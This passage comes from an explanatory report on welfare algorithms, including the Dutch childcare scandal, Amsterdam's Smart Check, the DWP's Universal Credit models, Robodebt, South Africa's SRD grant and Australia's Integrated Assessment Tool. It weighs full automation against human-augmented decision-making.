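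Some victims came under suspicion through a separate anti-fraud team rather than the model. The team investigated childcare agencies and stopped payments to their customers as a group, often without evidence against the individual parents. In 2017, three years before the regulator reported on the use of nationality, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 such families. It is unclear how many families came under suspicion because of the model and how many because of the agency they used.

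In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax administration. The cabinet resigned the following month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and was still processing their compensation in 2025.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam set out to build a fraud model that would not repeat the scandal. The model, Smart Check, screened applications for social assistance, the last-resort benefit for people without enough income or savings. Caseworkers were choosing which applications to send for investigation, and the city hoped a model could do this more fairly and with fewer needless investigations. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes the project, based on unusually good access to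 it.

The designers trained the model on about 3,400 earlier investigations. They gave it 15 facts about each applicant, including assets and previous benefit claims, but left out nationality, gender, age and postcodes. They chose a type of model that lets people see how much each fact adds to a score. An investigator would still decide whether anything was wrong with a flagged application.

Even so, tests before the launch showed that the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The designers tried to correct this by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted for more and others for less.

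To illustrate the correction with invented numbers, suppose investigators found a problem in 60 of 100 cases involving applicants with a migration background, and in 45 of 100 cases involving other applicants. If each of the 60 cases counts as 0.55 of a case and the 40 without a problem count in full, the model learns from 33 problems in 73 cases, or about 45%, the same rate as in the other group. The correction removes the difference from the records whether it came from prejudiced investigators or from real differences between the applicants.

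The attempt to remove bias from Smart Check worked on the test data. But when the city ran a three-month pilot on real applications in 2023, the system was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applicants than the city had hoped, and was no better than caseworkers at identifying applications with a problem.

One probable reason is that the designers had balanced the model on people already selected for investigation, while the pilot covered ordinary new applicants. Weights that even out error rates in the first group may not do so in the second. The pilot was also small, so some of the new disparity might have been chance. Either way, the city had no evidence that the model was fairer than the caseworkers.

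Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the Smart Check project in late 2023, after the city had spent roughly €500,000 on it. Caseworkers continued to select applications themselves. The city's Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients and their advocates, had opposed the project from early on. Its members objected to treating applicants as suspects at all, so lower error rates would not have resolved their objection.

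The results show a disparity, but no court or regulator found that Smart Check discriminated. They also reflect poorly on the caseworkers, because the model roughly matched them. Cancelling Smart Check protected applicants from a new source of error but left any existing prejudice in the manual selection unchanged.

### Britain's Universal Credit models

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used its model for Universal Credit advances since 2021, on far more people than Smart Check was used on. Until then, every claimant had to attend an appointment before getting an advance. The DWP trained the model on past claims and fraud referrals, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, a 2024 account of a report by the national auditor. The auditor had already noted some evidence of bias towards selecting older claimants.

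Claimants learned little about the Department for Work and Pensions' (DWP) AI fraud detection system until the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an internal fairness analysis through a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The DWP had blacked out the details, arguing that fraudsters could exploit them. According to Tech Monitor, it had not analysed race, sex, sexual orientation, religion, pregnancy and maternity, or gender reassignment.

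The fuller assessment that the Department for Work and Pensions published in July 2025 gives figures that compare groups by how often the model flagged their requests and how often staff then refused payment. A ratio of 1 means the rate was the same as in the comparison group, and the department treats ratios below 0.80 or above 1.25 as notable.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag led to refusal |
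|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |

The extreme figure of 49 for the oldest group describes claimants who made up only 0.1% of the data, since most people that age cannot claim Universal Credit. Their flags rarely led to a refusal, so the model was clearly inaccurate for this group, but the errors affected very few people.

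The difference by nationality affects many more people. The model flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals. Flags led to refusal about as often in both groups, so the model passes a test of equal precision, but non-UK nationals were therefore also more than twice as likely to have a request needlessly delayed by a flag and then approved. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how far staff refusals reflect real fraud, which can't be determined from these figures.

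The department's test of a good result is rather lenient, because it accepts a disparity if both ratios point in the same direction. Couples pass because the model flagged them a little less often than single people and staff also refused them less often. Yet a flag on a couple was about a quarter as likely to lead to refusal as a flag on a single person. That ratio is lower than the 0.58 for claimants aged 55 to 65, which the department counted as a sign that the model was not working as well as it should.

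The assessment concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination, and that keeping the model was reasonable and proportionate. The department argued that it had to act against fraud, and that demanding evidence from every claimant would burden them all. It pointed out that staff always decide whether to refuse a request, and that a refused claimant can ask again. It promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

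Critics were not satisfied, partly because age was still the only legally protected characteristic that the department had tested, so it could not examine combinations such as older disabled women. *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reported that Amnesty International told MPs the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had earlier concluded that the department had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. Public Law Project itself says that the system discriminated against older people, disabled people and some nationalities. The published analyses show disparities, some of them large, but do not establish unlawful discrimination.

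The model's benefit is smaller than the department's public statements suggest. In a letter to MPs, the DWP put the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected after the model flagged them. It said its wider controls had saved much more. Trendall asked whether the model's savings exceeded its cost, and the department did not say. Outsiders can learn little from the official record of the tool because the department withheld 17 fields in it.

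The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into whether the model disadvantaged them. It closed the matter in August 2026 with no further action, after the department showed it classified material and assured it that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor, according to IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). That assurance, if correct, would rule out the practice that the Dutch regulator condemned. It does not explain why the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, though other differences between the groups could, and nobody outside can check the evidence.

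The department has been moving towards wider use, piloting similar models for undeclared partners, self-employment, savings and housing. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports disparities in pilot tools as well. In October 2026, an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and with what results for each protected group. The department replied that it did not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026)).

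Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported a live test of a model that picks existing claims for a Targeted Case Review. According to Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*, such a review checks whether someone is getting the right amount. It may also uncover fraud. The October answer and the November test are compatible only because a review is not formally a fraud investigation, though that difference may matter little to the person under review. The department says staff will make all the decisions. Researchers have warned that some claimants could be at a disadvantage.

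### Australia's Robodebt

The government used Robodebt, which ran from 2016 to 2020, to try to recover overpaid benefits. The scheme compared the earnings people had reported to the benefits agency with tax office records, and made no predictions. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave income for longer periods, often a whole year, so the scheme averaged that income across the fortnights.

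Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses the job and lives on benefits for the rest. They truthfully tell the agency that they earned nothing while on benefits. The tax office has their yearly income as A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
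| Real income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 |

The yearly total is right, but the person now appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits. Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. An income of A$1,000 would cut it by A$400, so over 13 fortnights the scheme would calculate a debt of A$5,200, although the person owes nothing.

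Averaging income gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage all year, but people with steady wages rarely need unemployment benefit. In *Robodebt*, the public policy scholar Moynihan identifies this assumption of stable income as the scheme's central fault. The error affected people with casual, seasonal or interrupted work. The scheme did not target an ethnic group or a sex, and the inquiries did not need to show a disparity between groups to condemn it.

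The agency also assumed that people who did not respond to its letter agreed with its estimate, which turned bad estimates into debts. It sent the letter to the address on its files and asked the person to respond online. The letter gave no phone number and did not say which period the supposed overpayment covered. On the website, people had to scroll through a legalistic document and click "Next". According to Moynihan, text at the bottom explained that clicking meant admitting the overpayment and accepting a repayment plan. The agency could then take money from a tax refund and pass any remaining debt to private debt collectors.

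Before Robodebt, compliance officers had generally checked a mismatch themselves, for instance by asking an employer for pay records. The scheme moved that work to the person accused, who might need payslips from a café that had closed five years earlier. In early 2016, compliance officers warned managers that the agency was raising debts without proof, but the managers dismissed the warnings. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, asked the government to suspend the scheme that December, but it continued for more than three years.

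Ministers defended the scheme as a way to protect taxpayers' money, and officials argued that anyone who disagreed with a figure could correct it. Managers judged success by gross savings, so an inflated debt made the scheme look more successful until somebody overturned it.

The government conceded in a Federal Court case in November 2019 that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaging alone. A settlement worth A$1.8 billion followed, and nearly 381,000 people received compensation or had their debts reduced to zero. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and the provisions for vulnerable people "hopelessly inadequate". It also heard from families who linked the debts to suicides. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

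### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

In South Africa, the dispute is about automated checks that stop people from getting the Social Relief of Distress grant at all, whereas Robodebt took back money people had already received. The grant, which began during the pandemic, pays R370 a month (about US$23) to adults with almost no income. This amount is well below the official food poverty line. About 8 million people receive the grant, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026).

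Regulations of April 2022 required people to apply online and made the software's decision final in many cases. The software searches government databases for other income and checks the applicant's bank account. It excludes anyone who appears to have more than R624 a month (Wits University, *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants*, 2026).

Like averaging, the bank check replaces the fact that matters with one that is easier to obtain. One test was whether the applicant had received any bank deposit, but a deposit could be a loan or money held for someone else. If a woman's brother sent her R700 to buy their mother's medicine, she would look too well off for the grant, although she would have no more to live on. This example is invented, but the legal scholar Mark Gaffley describes this type of error in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide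 who gets a social grant* (2026).

Gaffley reports that 16 million people benefited at the start and 5.6 million in 2022, against a government estimate of 18.3 million in the target group. The regulations changed several things at once, so not all of that fall can be counted as wrongful exclusion. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign #PayTheGrants told the appeal court that the database checks had a 33% error rate and that the state rejected 99% of appeals (Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). Both figures come from one side in a lawsuit, but if the error rate is even roughly right, the rejection rate means that appeals corrected almost none of the mistakes. People could apply and appeal only online.

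The two organisations won in the High Court in Pretoria on 23 January 2025. Judge Leonard Twala declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those on bank and database checks. He ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the income threshold in line with the cost of living, and increase the grant over time. According to the headline of Roberts (2026), *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people*, the judge saw an "ulterior purpose" in the system's design.

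The court also found that online-only applications affected the right to equality. This problem goes further than Robodebt's errors because people without a phone, data or digital skills faced an obstacle that other poor people did not. The court did not need to find that the software scored any ethnic group differently, and accurate databases would not remove the obstacle.

The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the National Treasury warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, which it called unaffordable. Damons (2026) reported in *South Africa* that the judges asked whether the state's kiosks and other help were enough for people who could not afford a cellphone. The Treasury's argument about the size of the grant is serious, but it does not bear on whether a particular deposit was income, and the state would still have to choose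 the right recipients even if it could afford only 8 million grants.

The court had not ruled by 25 November 2026. The government has extended the grant until March 2028 and is holding back its plan for a permanent income support policy until the ruling.

### The part people played

People were involved in all five cases, at different points and with different powers.

| System | What staff could do about a case | Decisive human choice |
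|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefit | Review it, without knowing the reason for the score | Officials used nationality and reclaimed whole sums for small faults |
| Smart Check | Investigate and decide | The alderman cancelled the model after the pilot |
| Universal Credit advances | Approve or refuse a flagged request | The department kept the model and promised to retrain it |
| Robodebt | Very little before the debt arose | Managers dismissed staff warnings |
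| South African grant | Little, where the software's verdict was final | The government made online checks and appeals the only route |

Robodebt and the South African grant best support putting a person back into the decision. An official who looked at payslips, or asked what a deposit was for, could have caught many of the errors. The Dutch scandal supports that remedy less, because officials did review the high-scoring applications, and their own harshness caused much of the harm.

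In Britain, staff can stop a wrong flag from becoming a wrong refusal, and the refusal figures suggest that they often do. They cannot undo the delay, and only the people who run the model can change how often it flags requests from non-UK nationals. Amsterdam was the only place where someone with power over the model acted before full deployment. Groot Wassink relied on error rates from the whole pilot, which no caseworker could have seen from a single file.

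## The case for letting the system decide

When Amsterdam cancelled Smart Check, caseworkers went on selecting applications by their own judgement, although nobody had shown that judgement to be fairer. People who favour automated decisions think critics often make the mistake of examining the software closely while hardly looking at the officials it would replace. They argue that two applicants in the same situation should get the same answer, and that officials often give them different ones, sometimes out of prejudice. A written procedure treats both applicants alike, outsiders can check it, and it is quick, which matters to someone who has run out of money. Healthed describes the promise as replacing fallible human judgement with something "more consistent, efficient and fair".

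The position also implies that officials should not make the final decision. If they can change the result whenever they disagree with it, decisions will again vary from one official to another.

### How much officials disagree

An official who approves more applications than a colleague may have received stronger cases. The most convincing studies therefore come from offices that distribute cases roughly at random. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), the legal scholars Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag examined asylum decisions in the United States. In the Miami immigration court, Colombians had a 5% chance of winning asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another.

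Those two judges were extremes. *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (2013), a study of American disability benefits by the economists Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand, gives a better idea of the ordinary difference between decision-makers. It estimated that for about 23% of applicants, getting the benefit depended on which examiner they were assigned.

There is evidence of prejudice in German welfare offices. For *Multiple Dimensions of Bureaucratic Discrimination* (2017), Johannes Hemker and Anselm Rink sent the offices emails from invented people asking about benefits. The offices replied about equally often whatever the sender's apparent origin, but people who did not seem German got worse answers, which might discourage them from applying. The gap looked larger in offices run by local governments than in those run by the national bureaucracy. That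 fits the idea that standard procedures restrain prejudice, although the two kinds of office also differ in other ways. Automating the eligibility decision would not help anyone whom a poor reply had already discouraged from applying.

Inconsistency does harm even when officials are right on average. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use a standard formula from statistics to show this:

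Overall error = bias² + noise²

Overall error is the average squared distance between the decisions and the right answers. Bias is the average mistake, and noise is how widely the mistakes scatter around that average, measured as a standard deviation. Suppose officials assign home care levels with no bias but a noise of one level, which gives an overall error of 1. A rule that puts everyone exactly half a level too low has an overall error of 0.25, so by this measure the biased rule is much better than the unbiased officials.

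The same arithmetic can also hide a serious injustice. A rule could be exactly right for nine people in ten and three levels too low for the tenth. Its overall error would be 0.9, still slightly lower than the officials'. But the people it fails may all have the same illness, and under a binding rule they have no chance of getting a more perceptive assessor next time. The rule is an improvement only if a smaller average error can justify a large, predictable error for a few people.

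### Formulas against experts

Consistency is useful only if the formulas are also reasonably accurate. Psychologists have compared formulas with experts since Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), and the formulas have generally done well. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such comparisons from health and human behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. The formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal.

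The experts did relatively worse when they had information from an interview. This casts doubt on the view that talking to applicants at home is the best part of a care assessment. One likely explanation is that people weigh the same fact differently from day to day, or let a vivid impression outweigh duller facts that matter more.

Meehl also described an exception, in which a person should overrule the formula. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he broke his leg this morning, you should ignore the prediction, because the formula's designer could not have allowed for every rare event. But Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that experts see too many exceptions of this kind, and so introduce more errors than they correct.

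This research supports automated social assessment less strongly than it appears to, because the comparisons concerned things that researchers could eventually check, such as a diagnosis or a later event. There is no way to check how many hours of home care a person needed, so although a formula for care funding may be more consistent than an assessor, its designers cannot claim it is more accurate.

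A model may also outperform an expert without being very accurate. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported that 160 teams of researchers used years of detailed survey data to predict six outcomes for families, including eviction and hardship. The best predictions were not very accurate, and were only slightly better than those of a simple model with four variables. Newer methods may do better, but an agency should still check how often a model is right before letting it decide, regardless of how accurate its caseworkers are.

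### A procedure that outsiders can check

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, makes the argument about auditing most fully. It starts from the fact that it is hard to prove a person discriminated. An official who refuses an application can give a respectable reason, and may sincerely believe it. An investigator has to infer the real reason from a set of decisions that may be too small or too varied to show a pattern.

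An investigator can separately examine which outcome a predictive model's designers told it to predict, which facts they gave it and which past cases they used. The investigator can then change one of these choices and run the model again, but cannot rerun ten years of a doctor's referrals with a different aim. Obermeyer and colleagues changed the outcome in the American health model from cost to illness and measured how many more Black patients qualified.

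The argument by Kleinberg and his co-authors holds only if organisations keep the data and design records and investigators can see them. People who cite the argument sometimes omit this condition. Without those safeguards, discrimination can be as hard to detect in a model as in a person's decisions. The British department's official record of its advances model has 17 fields withheld and falls well short of what the argument requires.

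Even where the condition holds, it does not follow that the software should make the final decision. An agency can audit a tool that only advises, and record every override with the official's reason. The final decisions would be harder to audit than the tool alone, because some of them would again rest on one person's judgement. But an auditor could still see where the official had overridden the tool.

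### Help that people do not have to ask for

Automation most clearly helps poor people when it gives them something without an application. Massachusetts used to automatically place people who qualified for free health insurance in a plan if they had not chosen one. In *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?* (2025), Mark Shepard and Myles Wagner found that enrolment fell by 33% when the state stopped doing this and people had to take one extra step. Those who dropped out were disproportionately young, healthy and economically disadvantaged.

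Speed can also justify a fairly rough tool. During the pandemic, Togo wanted to send cash to poor people by mobile phone but had no full register of who was poor. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken et al., 2022) tested a model that estimated poverty from patterns of phone use. The model wrongly left out 4% to 21% fewer people than the geographic methods the government was considering. A full register would have done better still, but none existed, and people needed money for food.

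In both cases the software found people to help. Wrongly enrolling someone in a free insurance plan costs the state some money but does that person little harm. South Africa's grant checks used similar data matching to find people to refuse, and a false match there left someone without R370 they needed for food.

### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

Australia has gone further than most countries in letting the system decide. When the Support at Home program began on 1 November 2025, assessors lost the power to change the level of ongoing home care funding that the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) produces.

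The government argues that the old system gave people with similar clinical needs very different help, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Greg Pugh, a senior health department official, told a Senate hearing in April 2026 that "the old system wasn't working", The Medical Republic reported. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20% to 25% of home care packages at level four, the highest in the old programme, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. Pugh also pointed to A$4 billion in unspent package funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed.

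These figures are suggestive, but they are much weaker evidence than the studies of randomly assigned cases. Some areas may have had frailer applicants. People may also leave money unspent because they cannot find a provider rather than because they need less care.

The other half of the case is that money is limited. If one assessor is generous, someone else may wait longer or get less, and standard rules are a way to share the budget consistently. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to the Senate, accepts that the tool is meant to produce consistency. But she considers that many of the programme's features, whatever their purpose, also ration access and limit government spending. A uniform rule can do this too, because it can share a small budget equally among similar people and still give each of them too little.

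#### What the tool calculates

Internal papers released by the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing describe a calculation in three layers. The algorithm first uses the assessor's answers to identify what the person can do, such as washing or walking. It then accounts for how far existing help meets the person's needs. The last layer adjusts for "compounding factors", which make life more complicated for one person than for another with similar abilities and help.

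The legal rules set out the first two layers. The third consists of regression equations, which the rules do not specify, as an official noted in an October 2025 email. A regression equation takes its weights from past data, so this rule-based tool has a statistical part, although the weights stay fixed until the department changes them. The official also wrote that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm, because "it is not a black box model".

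Assessors can still override the result to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, including end-of-life care, but they cannot move someone from level three to level four of ongoing support. In its prepared answers, the department allowed no exception for First Nations people but told assessors to consider culturally appropriate tests within the tool. It also planned to monitor overrides and raise any improper ones with the assessors' employers.

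This arrangement moves discretion to the start of the process, when an assessor decides how to record what an older person says and does. Pugh himself said that the tool "is only as strong as the information entered into it". Around 24% of assessments take place by phone, and an assessor on the phone to Mrs Walsh, the fictional applicant described earlier, could not have seen her burnt pans. An assessor visiting her home could see them and write a note, but the algorithm does not use the notes. The notes go into the support plan, which sets out how to use the funding once the algorithm has fixed the amount.

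The tool always gives equal funding to people with equal answers, but it guarantees equal funding for people with equal needs only if assessors record those needs in the same way. The department could measure how consistently assessors do this by sending two of them separately to the same sample of people and comparing the resulting funding levels.

#### What the trials tested

If staff asked how they could know that the algorithm would produce the correct result, the department's prepared answer was that it had built the algorithm on more than 22,000 assessments so that funding would be consistent. But a rule can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, so this didn't show that the results would be correct.

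The assessments came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023, mainly to collect data for designing the funding levels. The department asked the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the data suited that purpose. Taylor Fry did not review the modelling. It mainly considered a system that would run alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25, and called it prudent to run such systems for a time before they affected anyone's money. Its remit did not cover whether the tool could replace the human decision-maker. It also found that assessors used the cognition tests very little in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. The trial may therefore have collected less data on people with dementia than readers would expect from the total of 22,002.

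The department has since cited a larger set of evidence, the more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm. These should have covered a wider range of cases. Whether they made the algorithm more accurate depends on what the department compared its results with. If the department used the levels that human assessors had chosen, it tuned the algorithm to the same judgements it had called unreliable.

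Aged Care Guide reports that, according to evidence at another Senate hearing, the department never trialled the algorithm before its introduction. This and the talk of 22,000 trials can both be true, because assessors tried out the questions on thousands of people and the department used the answers to build the algorithm. Testing the finished algorithm would have meant comparing its funding levels with an independent judgement of what people needed. A small 2022 trial, in which actors played the older people, did not test the binding version either, because assessors could still override the result.

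#### Complaints and reviews

MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) reports hundreds of complaints from assessors, families and advocacy groups. The charity represents people with motor neurone disease, which can take away movement and speech within months. A tool that scores what someone can do on the day of the visit could easily underestimate what they will need by the time help arrives. An experienced assessor would know this but can no longer raise the funding level to account for it.

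Critics soon compared the reforms to Robodebt. In February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the aged care minister in Parliament whether they were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Both systems remove staff judgement, but Robodebt had no lawful basis, whereas the law requires aged care officials to follow the tool.

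People can ask the department to review their funding level within 28 days. At the April hearing, officials said they had registered about 800 requests for review of assessment decisions and finalised 181, of which 24 (13%) led to a different decision. Later figures in Aged Care Guide look much worse for the tool. Reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while people withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers changed or set aside 59% of the decisions they ruled on, or 24% of all requests in these four groups.

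Neither percentage is the tool's error rate. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a bad result, which raises the percentages. But some people with a bad result will be too ill or confused to ask, so the figures leave out errors in their cases. The reviews do show that the department got a fair number of cases wrong, whether because of the algorithm or the answers that assessors gave it.

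The tool has not made help arrive quickly either. Automating the calculation of a level saves older people little time because they still have to wait for an assessor first, and a complex assessment can take up to three hours. In July 2026, the Inspector-General was still criticising long waits for both assessments and services.

#### The Ombudsman's report and the changes planned for 2027

The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on the tool on 26 October 2026 and concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman found that public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's answers turn into a result. The department had also not followed two recommendations from the Robodebt Royal Commission. The first was to provide plain-language explanations, a route to review, and public access to the rules and algorithms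 behind automated decisions. The second was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions.

The Ombudsman described the tool as a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. The official who had written the opposite a year earlier was not necessarily wrong, because an expert with the equations could follow the calculation, but the public did not have them. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, eleven months after its results became binding, and the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outsiders could use that information to reproduce a result. For most of its first year, the tool lacked the openness to inspection that Kleinberg and his co-authors count as the great advantage of algorithms.

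The Ombudsman pointed out that the 22,000 trials and the consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. But the Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or measure how often people received a wrong one. The report is strong evidence of poor explanation and weak safeguards, but it does not show that the tool makes worse decisions than the assessors did. The department has not shown that the tool makes better decisions either.

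The Ombudsman recommended changing the law so that officials could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department merely noted this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, which is due to report in the first half of the year.

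Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, has gone further by introducing a bill that would let assessors vary the result when, in their clinical judgement, it is inaccurate. It would also let people assessed since November 2025 seek a reassessment, according to HelloCare (2026). A Senate committee is examining the whole programme, including prices, hardship assistance and the effect on hospitals (Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs, *Support at Home Program*, terms of reference).

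The government has some reason to prefer a narrow exception. If assessors could change any result they thought inaccurate, an applicant's result might again depend on whether the assessor was generous or strict. A list of permitted reasons would limit this, but it would also bring back Meehl's broken-leg problem, because nobody can list in advance every unusual fact that should change a result.

### Which decisions suit automation

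The argument for automation is strongest when the rule is clear, the agency already holds the facts, and mistakes are easy to undo. An energy bill discount for everyone who receives a certain benefit meets all three conditions. An official reviewing each case would add delay and perhaps prejudice, and would rarely find anything to correct.

Clear rules are not enough if the facts are wrong. Robodebt and South Africa's bank check both applied their rules consistently, but to figures that did not show people's real income.

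Home care meets the conditions even less well. The law now states a clear rule, but the rule stands in for a judgement about need, which no database records and the agency learns about mostly from one conversation. A reviewer can raise someone's funding later, but that can't undo a fall in the bathroom or an unwanted move to a nursing home in the meantime.

An agency could, however, let software grant the clear cases at once and leave refusals and low awards to a person, much as Britain does with benefit advances. Most applicants would get a faster decision. Inconsistency would return only in the cases that officials decided, and those applicants would have someone who could take account of a broken leg or a burnt pan.

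## The case for augmented intelligence

Supporters of augmented intelligence argue that an official who sees a tool's result, and can depart from it, will decide better than either would alone. They can therefore accept most of the criticism of unaided officials.

### From helping engineers to protecting applicants

The idea is much older than welfare algorithms. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force, the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to help people understand and solve complex problems. He imagined an architect designing a building on a screen while the computer worked out the effects of each change. He also tied a pencil to a brick and tried writing with it, to show how much thinking depends on tools.

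Engelbart wanted to improve a whole system made up of a person, their language, tools and methods, and their training in using them. By that standard, adding a score to an official's screen is not enough to augment the official. The architect in his example used the computer for his own work, whereas a welfare official uses it to assess applicants, who are the ones affected by the result. A tool can therefore make the official's job easier without improving the decision.

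The American Medical Association, the largest organisation of doctors in the United States, adopted the term "augmented intelligence" in a 2018 policy to stress that AI should assist doctors rather than replace them. The policy also asked designers to address bias and avoid worsening disparities in health care. By then the term was partly a promise that humans would stay in charge. Doctors and caseworkers have an obvious interest in that promise because their jobs could be at stake, so it needs support from people whose jobs are not.

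In *Humans Must Control Human-Serving AI*, Sanders (2023) argues that software should get more freedom in routine, low-risk tasks, while in deciding eligibility for benefits it can "augment human expertise but not replace it". Sanders, who then ran an American nonprofit that helps people claim benefits, points to Robodebt, which bypassed the officers who used to check mismatches. He borrows the principle of keeping a human in the loop from debates about weapons, where he admits that nobody knows whether human control can keep pace.

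Pérez-Ortiz, in *Will AI replace policymakers?*, makes a similar case for government policymaking, arguing partly that AI usually lacks common sense and reasoning. Claims about what AI cannot do go out of date quickly, so the argument holds up better if it rests on what an official can find out and be held accountable for, as the four premises below do.

### Staff know things the data leave out

An official can learn facts that the software has no field for, such as the burnt pans in the kitchen of Mrs Walsh, the fictional applicant for home care. Only a person who meets the applicant can take into account facts that the tool's designers did not foresee.

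But knowing more does not always lead to better decisions. In the research comparing experts with formulas, the experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the person. When decisions are yes-or-no, officials reduce the number of errors only if more than half of their overrides are correct. Suppose a tool gets 100 of 1,000 applicants wrong, and officials override 80 of its results. If 50 of those overrides correct a mistake, the other 30 create new ones, and the total falls from 100 errors to 80. If only 30 correct a mistake, the total rises to 120.

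Officials therefore have to be right more than half the time when they disagree with the tool. If they picked those cases at random, they would be right one time in ten.

Supporters can reply that officials need to be more accurate than the tool only in the cases where they override it. An agency can make this more likely by asking officials to name the specific fact that justifies each override. A colleague can check a reason like "She burnt two pans and her calendar is a month behind," but mostly can't check "she seemed frail."

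### Staff can notice when a tool fails a group

Suppose a tool counts missed phone calls as a failure to cooperate. A caseworker who meets several deaf claimants with poor scores could soon work out the cause, even if the tool's designers had never thought about deaf people.

Most disparities are harder to see than that. A caseworker handles a small share of an agency's cases and never meets the people the tool wrongly passed over. No employee reading files one at a time could have calculated that the British advances model flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals. An official who already distrusts foreigners may also take a biased score as confirmation.

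Statistics can miss problems too. To detect bias statistically, analysts need a reliable measure of the right answer and a record of who belongs to each group, which agencies often do not keep. Robodebt's managers took its totals as a sign of success and dismissed the warnings of compliance officers who had looked at individual cases. There is therefore good reason to have staff look at cases, but their observations help other claimants only if somebody collects them and has the power to change the tool.

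### A named person can give reasons and take responsibility

An applicant can ask an official to explain a refusal, and the agency can hold the official accountable if the refusal was careless or prejudiced. Software cannot be held accountable in this way, even if it prints an explanation.

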